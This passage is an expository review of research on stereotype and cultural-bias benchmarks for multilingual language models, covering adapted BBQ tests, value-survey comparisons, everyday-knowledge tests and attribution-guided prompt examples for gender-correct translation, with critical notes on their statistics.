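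Other languages mark gender on too many words. In French, "Women talk a lot" and "Men talk a lot" could become *Les femmes sont bavardes* and *Les hommes sont bavards*. Half of the words differ, so the score is no longer a fair comparison. Névéol and colleagues used *parlent à tort et à travers* (roughly, "talk without thinking") in both sentences, because the verb form is the same for men and women.

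In a test that uses questions, the same kind of agreement can reveal the answer. The Spanish question *¿Quién es mala en matemáticas?* ("Who is bad at maths?") uses a feminine adjective, so it points to the girl regardless of the story. The wording *¿A quién se le dan mal las matemáticas?* avoids this because it has the same meaning but doesn't indicate the person's gender.

### What careful adaptation changes

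Jin and colleagues compared their test with a machine translation of BBQ to check whether this work affects the results. The table covers only the templates that kept the original stereotype and group, so the differences come from the wording and local details such as shop names. The bias scores are for ambiguous questions, and the accuracies are for questions whose story gives the answer.

| Model | Bias score, adapted by hand | Bias score, machine-translated | Accuracy, adapted by hand | Accuracy, machine-translated |
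| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-v1 | 0.296 | 0.205 | 87.2% | 76.6% |
| Claude-v2 | 0.151 | 0.105 | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.183 | 0.120 | 80.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 94.9% | 86.2% |
| CLOVA-X | 0.048 | 0.043 | 70.8% | 56.8% |

Every model in the table understood the machine translation less well and also appeared less biased on it. Jin and colleagues suggest that poorer understanding made the models appear less biased, because a model that only partly understands a story has less chance to apply a stereotype to it. The pattern was less regular for templates with a changed group, where GPT-4 had a higher bias score on the machine translation.

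The templates written specially for Korea produced the lowest accuracy and the highest bias scores on ambiguous questions. A test made only by translation would have missed the stereotypes these models handled worst.

In *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) applied the Korean method to Filipino. They adapted 71 templates about gender and sexual orientation and wrote 52 new ones. One new template is about a car that breaks down, based on the Philippine stereotype that *tomboys* (masculine lesbians and trans men) are good with cars.

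They also found that running a test once can be misleading, because chatbots usually pick words partly at random. The researchers repeated the whole test 50 times with different random seeds. On the stereotype that women are more emotional than men, the score ranged from −1 to 1 between runs, with averages of 0.57 for Llama-SEA-LION and 0.22 for SeaLLMs, two models trained on Southeast Asian languages. A single run could have shown either model as extremely biased or as biased in the opposite direction.

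Llama-SEA-LION also scored 0.78 on the stereotype "women are nurses, men are doctors" when the story stated who had which job, which means its answers often did not reflect the information in the story.

### Which languages have tests

Korean and Filipino are among the better-documented languages. In a 2025 survey, Gamboa and colleagues examined 124 tests from papers published through 2024. Many tests cover several languages, and counting each language separately gave 376 single-language tests in 67 languages. Chinese had the most (30), followed by Spanish (28), French and German (24 each) and Arabic (20). About 64% were in Indo-European languages, and 70% were in languages in the two best-resourced groups of a standard classification.

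The number of speakers doesn't explain this distribution. Among the world's 35 most widely spoken languages, Hausa, Javanese and three others had no tests, and nine more, including Swahili and Persian, had fewer than five.

The range of topics was also narrow. About 87% of the 106 papers studied sexism, while 17% included nonbinary people. English tests don't include caste, a major source of prejudice in India, so translations of them don't cover it either.

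Researchers used three main ways to measure bias. About 41% of the papers analysed text that models generated, 33% compared word probabilities, as CrowS-Pairs does, and 30% measured distances between internal vectors. About 70% of the papers didn't try to reduce the bias they measured.

The makers of only 36% of the tests explicitly explained how they dealt with cultural differences. The makers of another 52% involved local annotators or other cultural insiders but didn't record the problems that came up. Some of those tests may be very good, but other researchers can't check whether they are.

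### Comparing languages

It is harder than it seems to tell whether a model stereotypes more in some languages than in others. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud (2025) translated BBQ questions with DeepL and gave them to GPT-4 in English, Chinese, Arabic, French and Spanish. On ambiguous questions about gender, the bias score was 0.22 in Arabic and 0.16 in Chinese and French. When the accompanying text gave the answer, the scores rose to 0.60 in Arabic, 0.53 in English and 0.51 in French. Liang and Mahmoud conclude that GPT-4 is more biased in Arabic and Spanish than in Chinese and English.

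Some of these numbers are inconsistent. On Arabic nationality questions where the story gave the answer, GPT-4 reportedly had 97% accuracy but a bias score of at least 0.50. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the correct answer matches the stereotype in 50. Even if all three wrong answers also matched the stereotype, only 53 answers would be biased, giving a score of 2 × 53/100 − 1 = 0.06. Either the sample was badly unbalanced or the score was calculated differently.

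The sample may well have been unbalanced, because the study used only the first 100 questions in each category. Most BBQ templates generate at least 100 questions. If the questions were in template order, the sample for a category such as religion could have covered only one or two stereotypes.

Liang and Mahmoud's second test ranks both categories and languages differently from BBQ. In this test, the model attaches one of two labels to each word in a list, for example "Julia" or "Ben" to words about weddings and offices. Age had the lowest bias of any category on BBQ but the highest here, with scores above 0.75 in all five languages. English did well on BBQ but badly on the word lists. The study is therefore weak evidence for ranking languages, but it shows that the ranking can depend on the test.

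Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Contextual StereoSet*, found much smaller differences between languages. They used StereoSet, an English test in which a model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated ending. They translated 2,000 items into Hindi and Chinese and gave them to four models. The share of stereotypical choices differed from English by at most 2.4 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

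Changing the setting of an English prompt often had a larger effect. Setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 raised the share of stereotypical choices by up to 9.1 percentage points. DeepSeek v3.2 chose the stereotype between 60.0% and 76.3% of the time, depending on the country and year in the prompt. These country effects show how a model responds to a phrase like "living in India", not how it behaves for someone writing in Hindi.

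The prompts ask which ending "most people would consider typical", so a model can pick the stereotype because it knows the stereotype exists. The translated items were also originally American. The small differences suggest that these models recognise American stereotypes about equally well in English, Hindi and Chinese, but not that they are equally fair to people in India and China.

### Low scores and weak comprehension

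The Korean results contain the clearest case of a model with a low bias score because of poor comprehension. On ambiguous questions, KoAlpaca, a small Korean model, had a bias score of 0.017, slightly better than GPT-4's 0.026. But KoAlpaca chose one of the two people about 83% of the time instead of saying that the answer was unknown, and its choices were close to random. When the story gave the answer, KoAlpaca was right only 42% of the time, compared with 96% for GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly chose a person in only 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, though about 87% of those errors followed the stereotype.

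To show this, Jin and colleagues report the highest bias score each model could have had, given its accuracy. GPT-4's score was about 73% of its maximum, and KoAlpaca's was about 2%. GPT-4 rarely stereotypes, but when it wrongly picks someone, it usually picks the stereotypical person. We can infer almost nothing about KoAlpaca's fairness from its low score.

The same problem affects results in low-resource languages. Basu and Chakraborty translated StereoSet and also tested four models on artificial items made for each language. The table shows how often the models chose the stereotype.

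| Model | Swahili | Yoruba | Hausa | English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku | 0% | 3% | 25% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6% | 24% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 0% | 16% | 3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 0% | 16% | 3% |

Basu and Chakraborty think the near-zero figures in Swahili and Yoruba probably reflect limited ability in these languages rather than less bias. This is reasonable, but the table doesn't establish it. A model that understood nothing and guessed among three endings would choose the stereotype about a third of the time. The rates were also low in English, which these models understand well, so the items may have been poor at drawing out stereotypes. On the translated items, the same models chose the stereotype about as often in Swahili as in English (52% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and task).

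In work on Filipino, Gamboa and Lee found that a multilingual model's bias in a language depends partly on how much text in that language it was trained on. In the later question test, Llama-SEA-LION had been trained on the most Filipino text of the three models and was the most accurate, but it also had high bias scores on more of the stereotypes than the other two. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but measured bias in a low-resource language could rise as a model gets better at that language.

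A bias score in Swahili or Yoruba therefore needs an accompanying comprehension score, based on questions in the same language that have a clear answer. BBQ includes such questions, but paired-sentence tests such as CrowS-Pairs do not, so a score near 50% on a translated version could come from a model that has no preference for stereotypes or from one that barely understands the language.

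## Cultural bias in multilingual models, from 2022

Stereotype tests measure a model's associations with particular groups of people. Cultural bias concerns whose way of life the model treats as normal, and researchers use the term for three things. A model may favor Western names, foods and places in text where they don't belong. Its answers to questions about values may be closer to those of people in some countries than in others. Or it may answer questions about daily life more accurately for the United States than for Ethiopia. These need separate tests, because a model could correctly describe what Jordanians eat for breakfast and still give answers to moral questions that are closer to those of people in Finland.

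### Western foods in Arabic and Korean sentences

In the Arab world, people who say they are going for a drink usually mean coffee or tea. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) found that language models suggested alcohol even in Arabic sentences that mentioned Islamic prayer. To measure this bias, the researchers built CAMeL, a collection of 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, cities and other items associated with either Arab or Western culture. It also has 628 sentences based on Twitter posts, each with an item removed. Only an Arab item makes sense in 250 of these, such as a post about "my Arab cooking skills" that goes on to name a dish, while items from either culture would suit the other 378.

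Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, did the same for nine Asian languages, with 19,530 items and 2,173 sentences or longer passages. One of the Korean sentences means "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ___". To score it, a program puts Korean and Western drinks into the gap and records the probability that the model gives to each. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the Western drink is more likely:

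bias score = (1 / *NM*) Σᵢ Σⱼ [ *P*(*b*ⱼ | *c*) > *P*(*a*ᵢ | *c*) ]

Here *c* is the sentence, *a*ᵢ is one of *N* Korean drinks, *b*ⱼ is one of *M* Western drinks, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. The table gives a small worked example with invented probabilities.

| Korean drink | Probability | Is espresso (0.3%) more likely? | Is sangria (0.2%) more likely? |
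| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makgeolli (rice wine) | 2.0% | No | No |
| Sikhye (sweet rice drink) | 0.4% | No | No |
| Yuja-cha (citron tea) | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |

The Western drink wins two of the six comparisons, so the score is 33%. In the real test, 50 items from each culture give 2,500 comparisons per sentence. The researchers averaged the results over all sentences and over three random samples of items.

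A model that identified the culture each sentence called for should score close to 0%, and one that chose at random would score 50%. On the sentences that suit only one culture, the 16 models tested in Arabic mostly scored between 40% and 60%, and the four tested in Asian languages mostly scored between 30% and 40%. These results show that the models often failed to identify the right culture. Scores at or below 50% don't show a preference for Western culture, though people often describe the results that way.

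The score also depends on how common each word is, because the test, unlike CrowS-Pairs, compares the words that differ. In the example, yuja-cha comes out as less likely in both comparisons, perhaps only because people rarely write about it. The sentences that suit either culture help check for this effect, since they use items from the same lists. For the Asian languages, Naous and colleagues found that models scored only slightly higher on these sentences than on those that called for an Asian item. Mentioning Korea therefore did little to make Korean drinks more likely, which word frequency can't easily explain.

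The scores behind these averages vary widely. Some models scored near 75% for authors in Vietnamese and Japanese, while others scored near 5% for food in Chinese and Urdu. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Other tests do not always favour the West either. In Arabic, Naous and colleagues found that nearly all models more often misread a sentence as negative when it contained an Arab item. In stories, models used "poor" more for characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more for those with Western names. In the Asian languages, however, Llama and Gemma (from Meta and Google) tended to link Western items with negative sentiment. Qwen2.5 correctly picked out the item mentioned in a Japanese passage for 88.5% of Japanese items but only 69.6% of Western ones. In Vietnamese, it did better on Western items, with 88.0% correct compared with 73.7%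 for Vietnamese ones.

### Putting value surveys to models

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, gave an Anthropic chatbot 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys, the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys. They called this collection GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options, *P*, with the shares of people in a country who chose them, *Q*:

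similarity = 1 − √( ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*) ), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

With logarithms to base 2, the similarity is 1 if the two distributions match and 0 if they have no option in common. For each country, the researchers averaged the similarity over all the questions that people there had answered. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

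A model's answers can be closest to those of Americans and still differ widely from them. One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia, so the model counts as more American than Russian on this question.

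*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) covered 107 countries and territories but used only ten questions. Political scientists use these questions to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as tolerance and environmental protection), and the other from traditional to secular values. The researchers told five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, to answer as "an average human being", placed each model's answers on the map, and measured the straight-line distance to each country.

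All five models leaned towards self-expression values. GPT-4o was closest to Finland and furthest from Jordan. These default answers don't fit the prompt, which asked the models to answer as an average human being, who would presumably be nearer the middle of the map. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person born and living in a given country.

| Country or territory | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
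| --- | --- | --- |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country helped in 71% of cases with GPT-4o and in 81% with GPT-4-turbo, but it made the answers much worse for several countries that the default had fitted well. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the method with open-weight models and reports a cultural skew in these too. Naming the country again helped for many countries, and prompts optimised by a program helped further in several tests.

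### Objections to the surveys

A common objection is that a model's answers can change when someone rewords the prompt, so a single answer is weak evidence of its "values". Tao and colleagues repeated their test with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", averaged the results and saw no systematic effect of the wording. This reply is reasonable but partial, because they didn't reword the survey questions themselves. They acknowledge that the check was not comprehensive. Averaging can also hide variation between individual answers.

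A model's survey answers may also have little to do with how it behaves when someone asks for help with an email. People's answers to value surveys correlate with their behaviour, but nobody has established this for models, and both research teams warn against assuming it. They argue that only surveys provide comparable answers from large samples of people in many countries. That justifies using surveys to compare models with populations, but not to predict what advice a model will give.

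Another problem, which Durmus and colleagues note, is that models trained on human feedback tend to put most of their probability on one option. On any question that divides people, such a model will look unlike every country, even if it always picks the most popular answer. Part of the distance between models and populations may therefore reflect this overconfidence rather than a difference in values.

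### Everyday knowledge

People rarely write down everyday details such as what schoolchildren in Azerbaijan eat as a snack, so a model may not have read about them. For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had native speakers write 500 questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, then asked people in 16 countries and regions to answer them. They usually collected answers from five people per question and counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any of them.

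On average, the 16 models tested answered 79.2% of the questions correctly for the United States, 69.1% for Spain, 50.8% for Iran, 21.2% for northern Nigeria and 12.2% for Ethiopia, each in a local language. These scores depend on both knowledge of a culture and skill in its language. But language alone can't explain the gaps, because North and South Koreans both speak Korean and GPT-4 scored 31.6 percentage points lower for North Korea than for South Korea. The North Korean answers are less reliable than the others, though, because the researchers had few people to choose from.

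In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to more than 30 language-culture pairs and ran it as a competition, in which 62 teams made final submissions. On the new questions, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5% when it had to write a short answer and 92.7% when it chose among four options in English. The best team averaged 94.8% in the multiple-choice format. The wrong options are answers from other countries, so recognising the right one takes less knowledge than producing it.

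Some teams had perfect or near-perfect short-answer scores on the older questions, including those in Amharic about Ethiopia. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that the newer models had trained on these questions, which have been public since 2024, so the scores may overstate progress since then. The teams' results on the new questions are a better guide.

### Does a culture's own language help?

Myung and colleagues found that models answered questions about everyday knowledge better in the local language when a large or moderate amount of text was available in it, and better in English when the local language was low-resource. GPT-4.1 mostly followed this pattern in the 2026 competition.

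| Country or region | Local language | Score in local language | Score in English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Sweden | Swedish | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |

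A shortage of text doesn't explain the result for Morocco, because Arabic has plenty. The local answers may have included Moroccan dialect words, in which case a correct answer in standard Arabic would count as wrong. The scoring program requires an exact match after removing differences such as word endings, so it can score systems too low. When one team had people check its Persian answers, they rated the system 18 points higher than the program did. Some of the deficit in languages like Irish may therefore come from the scoring. Another team had its models answer in English, translated the answers back, and reported that machine translation helped with Irish and Basque. This suggests that the models could give some correct answers in English that they couldn't give in those languages.

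Durmus and colleagues translated their questions about values into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the model's answers did not become most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans and Canadians than like Russians.

Results for names and foods conflict on whether models are less biased in English. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, translated an expanded CAMeL into English and found that, in nearly all cases, models chose Arab items more reliably in English than in Arabic. With Camellia, the English versions generally had higher bias scores, between 40% and 70%. The two studies used different models and items, so it isn't clear whether Arabic is the exception.

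### Spotting bias in 13 languages

*MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tests whether models know customs and whether they recognise cultural bias. Language models wrote the questions from existing collections and translated each one into 13 languages. In one example, the model reads "We can't go to that store in the Mexican neighborhood" and must judge whether this is because "we might be forced to buy drugs". The right answer is "no". Each question has two variants. In this example, one variant changes the reason to language barriers, which is meant to change the answer to "yes". The other changes the neighbourhood to an American one, and the answer stays "no".

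Llama-3.3-70B did better in English than in the culture's own language for four northern and central European cultures. DeepSeek-V3 showed no such consistent pattern.

| Culture | Llama-3.3-70B, own language | Llama-3.3-70B, English | DeepSeek-V3, own language | DeepSeek-V3, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch | 77.3% | 90.7% | 84.0% | 85.3% |
| Polish | 89.6% | 95.8% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
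| Norwegian | 85.7% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Swedish | 86.4% | 93.9% | 84.8% | 89.4% |

These percentages are based on very few questions. They fit totals of 75 for Dutch, 48 for Polish, 63 for Norwegian and 66 for Swedish, so the Polish gap is only three answers. With the four cultures pooled, Llama answered about 93% of questions correctly in English and 84% in the local languages, a difference harder to attribute to chance. But the questions were first written in English, and Jin and colleagues found in their Korean test that models answered machine-translated questions less accurately than carefully adapted ones. The gap may therefore be due as much to the translations as to how well Llama handles Dutch or Polish prejudices.

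Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy often fell when they changed the questions, and concluded that the models had seen the original material in training. But in English, DeepSeek-V3 was right on 93.8% of the original bias questions and 93.7% of the variants that kept the same answer, but on only 58.2% of those that changed it. If the model had memorised the answers, both kinds of change should have lowered its accuracy. A tendency to answer "no" would explain the pattern better, and would be reasonable in a model with safety training. If the original answers are all "no", a model that always gives that answer would score 67% overall. The question about language barriers also makes an assumption about Mexicans, so it is debatable whether "yes" is the right answer.

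The same study also gives a reason not to test only in English. An earlier project had trained Mixtral on descriptions of customs, which raised its accuracy on bias questions in English by 5 to 15 points for most cultures. But in Swedish, its accuracy on questions about Swedish culture fell from 60% to 20%. The Swedish sample is also small, but accuracy dropped noticeably in Chinese, Japanese and Korean too.

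### Where the bias comes from

The most obvious explanation is that training data contains more about some cultures than others. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, checked this directly using OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They had the model write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. It produced more memorised, culture-specific items for cultures that appeared often in the data, and none for some rare ones. It also tended to produce extremely common items whatever culture the prompt named.

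Adding more training text in a language isn't enough to prevent cultural bias if that text is about other places. Naous and colleagues trained simple models, which only count four-word sequences, on six collections of Arabic text and scored them with CAMeL. Wikipedia, which developers often treat as a high-quality source, produced the most Western-leaning model, followed by international news and web pages. Local news and tweets produced the least Western-leaning models. This may be why even models trained only on Arabic had high bias scores.

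Translated text may be part of the problem. The researchers cite evidence that a large share of the web was machine-translated, so an Arabic page about food could be a translation of an American one. They also found that Arabic sentences with English-like grammar led to more Western choices. This evidence is indirect, and a proper test would be to train two models, one with the translated pages and one without.

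Some of the gap between Arab and Western items arises because some Arab names are also ordinary Arabic words, regardless of how much has been written about the items. Naous and Xu give the example of the dish *makloube*, whose name also means "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic. They tested whether models could read a passage and name the dish or place in it. In Arabic, Llama-3.3-70B identified 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones, while in English it identified nearly all of both. Among frequent Arab place names, models of about that size barely reached 70% when the name was also an ordinary word, while most models got close to 90% when it wasn't.

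This explains an odd result in the same study. Models could do poorly on rare names, as expected, but their accuracy also dropped sharply for words that appeared more than a million times. If most of those appearances are the ordinary word, the count greatly overstates how often the training data mentions the place. Words from other languages written in Arabic script cause a similar problem. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks the same as a Persian word for "weight".

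Tokenisation makes the ambiguity worse. Models did worst on place names that formed a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word, because the model then starts from the same vector for both meanings. A larger vocabulary usually makes processing a language more efficient, but in Arabic it also turns more common words into single tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on these place names than models with medium-sized ones.

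For the Asian languages, by contrast, a larger vocabulary went with lower bias scores. Qwen2.5 has more tokens than Llama-3.3 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean and did better in those languages, while Llama has more for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu and Vietnamese and did better in those. A vocabulary reflects the text it was built from, so the token counts may simply indicate which languages were most common in the model's training data. Ambiguity also can't explain why a model's answers to survey questions resemble those of Finns.

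Preference tuning, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, is a plausible cause of that. Most of the raters for the model that Durmus and colleagues studied were North Americans. Yet when the researchers varied the amount of preference tuning, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have made GPT-3.5 more secular than GPT-3, but OpenAI changed much else between the two. All five models leaned towards self-expression to a similar degree, even though, according to Tao and colleagues, OpenAI used preference tuning for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-3. This suggests that at least some of the lean came from another source, most likely the training text.

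### Should a model adapt to its user?

Even with perfect measurements, researchers would disagree about what a model should do. If it gives everyone the same answer, that answer will reflect some culture's values, at present mostly those of rich Western countries. Tao and colleagues worry that people who write with a model's help will express more trust or more support for gender equality than they intended, and could misrepresent themselves to coworkers. They recommend naming a country in the prompt, which also suits people who must write in English for work but don't want to sound American.

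The argument against adaptation is that a model may replace a Western default with a stereotype. Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians call it unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%, and the model generated an explanation that Russians hold conservative views, citing Orthodox Christianity. It gave "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose it. Neither answer resembles Russian opinion, and a Russian user could reasonably find the second insulting.

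Cultural adaptation is even riskier when the model has to guess who the user is. Language is a poor clue because, as Naous and colleagues point out, an Arabic speaker may live in Toronto and want suggestions that fit life there. Names are also unreliable, since models have written stories that portrayed characters as poor just because they had Arab names.

The disagreement is partly about different kinds of question. If someone asks what children in Ireland eat at school, they have named the culture, so a model that answers with an American snack is wrong. Adapting to a country the user has stated is also easy to defend when the subject is food, holidays or etiquette, though it doesn't always help. One team in the 2026 competition gave its model documents about each culture to consult, which improved its answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made those about Britain and the United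 States worse.

Moral and political questions are harder, because people within a country disagree. Even the best single "Russian answer" leaves out a large part of the population. Describing the range of views would be more accurate, but the model would need to know how common each view is, and the results on the question about unmarried couples suggest that this model did not.

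## Choosing example translations by word attribution, from 2023

Sant and colleagues hand-wrote their most effective prompt examples to suit the test. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) instead chose examples with an interpretability method. They measured how much the English pronoun contributed to each translated profession, looked for sentences in which it contributed least, and put correct translations of four of them in the prompt. Choosing examples this way requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

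### Integrated gradients

The scores come from integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It addresses a weakness of methods that use only the slope, or gradient, at the actual input. The researchers' example is the function

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

This rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient assigns *x* zero attribution, even though raising *x* from 0 to 2 changed the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, once "she" has made the Spanish article *la* almost certain in a translation, a slightly stronger "she" can make no difference.

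Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

Here *F* is the model's output, such as the probability of a word, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. For text, the baseline is usually a vector of zeros. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average slope is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output. With several inputs, the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). A later variant, integrated gap gradients, scores neurons instead of words.

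A program approximates the integral by adding up slopes at a number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its output changed less smoothly. Attanasio and colleagues used 16, so their scores may be fairly rough.

Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles. Their proof is a good reason to prefer the straight line to other paths, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs depend on choosing the type of method in advance. They don't show that the scores are the best description of what a language model does.

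A small test with real translations was not encouraging. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the software that Attanasio and colleagues used, and tested it on 49 Turkish sentences of the form "he/she is a ...". The translation system chose "she" in only five. The researchers expected the occupation to contribute more to the choice of pronoun for jobs whose US workforce was mostly men or mostly women. Two simpler gradient methods showed this pattern weakly, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.22, while integrated gradients showed no statistically significant correlation (0.09). The model may not follow US labour statistics, so this doesn't prove that the simpler methods are more accurate, but it shows that the choice of method can change the conclusion.

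### Measuring the pronoun's contribution

Attanasio and colleagues studied two instruction-tuned encoder-decoder models, Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) and mT0 (13 billion), translating WinoMT into Spanish and German. They calculated the pronoun's contribution to a profession in three steps:

1. Integrated gradients gives a score for every number in the vector of every English token, for each token of the translation.
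2. If a word consists of several tokens, the program merges their scores by keeping the one furthest from zero.
3. It then combines the scores for all the numbers in the pronoun's vector by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.

The last step discards the direction of the effect. Suppose a pronoun's vector had only two numbers, with scores of 0.3 and −0.4. Their sum is −0.1, so the pronoun made the chosen word slightly less likely. The combined score is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, which looks like a strong contribution. A high score could therefore mean that "she" helped to produce *la mecánica*, or that it made *el mecánico* less likely but the model chose it anyway.

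Without examples in the prompt, Flan-T5 was right on 65.1% of the Spanish sentences, compared with 55.2% for GPT-3.5 and 52.5% for mT0. Flan-T5 still did badly on sentences about women in jobs that people associate with men. It translated 39.5% of these correctly into Spanish, and mT0 only 11.5%.

Attanasio and colleagues report that when the models mistranslated a woman's profession, the pronoun contributed about 14% less than when they translated it correctly. For men, the differences were about 5% or less in either direction. The researchers conclude that the models overlook feminine pronouns when they make these mistakes.

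According to the caption of the researchers' table, positive numbers mean a higher score in correct translations, but the numbers for women are about −14, which would reverse the finding. The caption is probably wrong, because the results for sentences with "they" fit the researchers' interpretation. When Flan-T5 translated these sentences with a masculine Spanish form, the pronoun's median contribution was 0.09, compared with 0.16 when it used a feminine form.

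Even if the 14% average is right, it is a poor guide to individual sentences. In Spanish, Flan-T5's average pronoun score was highest for women in stereotypically male jobs, the group it translated least accurately. The researchers could also calculate scores only for translations in which they found the expected word for the profession, which were 64% of Flan-T5's Spanish translations and 39% of its German ones.

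### Four examples in the prompt

If the model tends to make little use of the pronoun in certain sentences, correct translations of those sentences might train it to use the pronoun more. Attanasio and colleagues took the WinoMT sentences with the lowest pronoun scores and sampled four, covering men and women in both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical jobs. They translated these themselves and put them before every new request. In one of the sentences this corrected, a librarian helped a CEO find a book "because it is her job". Flan-T5 translated "librarian" as *el bibliotecario* without the examples and as *la bibliotecaria* with them.

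With examples chosen by word attribution, Flan-T5's overall accuracy in Spanish rose from 65.1% to 72.2%, ΔG fell from 7.2 to 2.1, and ΔS fell from 35.1 to 19.6. Four randomly chosen examples, balanced in the same way, raised accuracy to 68.9% and lowered ΔG to 4.1 and ΔS to 22.2. More than half of the accuracy gain, and most of the reduction in ΔS, therefore came from having examples at all.

The remaining difference comes from an unfair comparison. Each WinoMT sentence mentions a second person whose gender is unknown, and the translator of an example has to choose a gender for that person. Attanasio and colleagues tried three versions of the guided examples, with these people all feminine, all masculine or randomly mixed, and the main results show whichever version did best. For the random examples, they report only the mixed version. The appendix gives the figures needed for a fairer comparison.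 Each cell below shows accuracy, ΔG and ΔS.

| Examples | Second person | Flan-T5, Spanish | Flan-T5, German | mT0, Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 65.1 / 7.2 / 35.1 | 67.5 / 2.3 / −1.2 | 51.9 / 29.7 / 33.8 |
| Random | Mixed | 68.9 / 4.1 / 22.2 | 67.4 / 5.5 / 24.4 | 46.6 / 25.1 / 11.7 |
| Guided | Mixed | 68.7 / 4.4 / 19.9 | 64.5 / −6.8 / −7.4 | 60.6 / 11.9 / 26.5 |
| Guided | Feminine | 72.2 / 2.1 / 19.6 | 65.1 / −6.1 / −8.2 | 60.8 / 9.9 / 21.1 |
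| Guided | Masculine | 70.3 / 3.4 / 24.1 | 69.8 / 2.3 / −10.4 | 58.2 / 16.0 / 31.0 |

When both sets of examples mix genders, the advantage of the guided examples disappears for Flan-T5 in Spanish (68.7% against 68.9%). In German, accuracy is 2.9 points lower with the guided examples than with the random ones, although ΔS is much closer to zero. Even the best German version is only 2.3 points more accurate than the model without examples, and it moves ΔS from −1.2 to −10.4, so the model now does noticeably better on sentences that go against the stereotype than on those that follow it.

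The best evidence for the method comes from mT0 in Spanish, where the model was 14 points more accurate with the guided examples than with the random ones. Part of that gap arises because the random examples lowered mT0's accuracy, but the guided ones also raised it by almost 9 points compared with using no examples. In German, mT0 failed when the prompt included examples, mostly producing nothing or text in another language.

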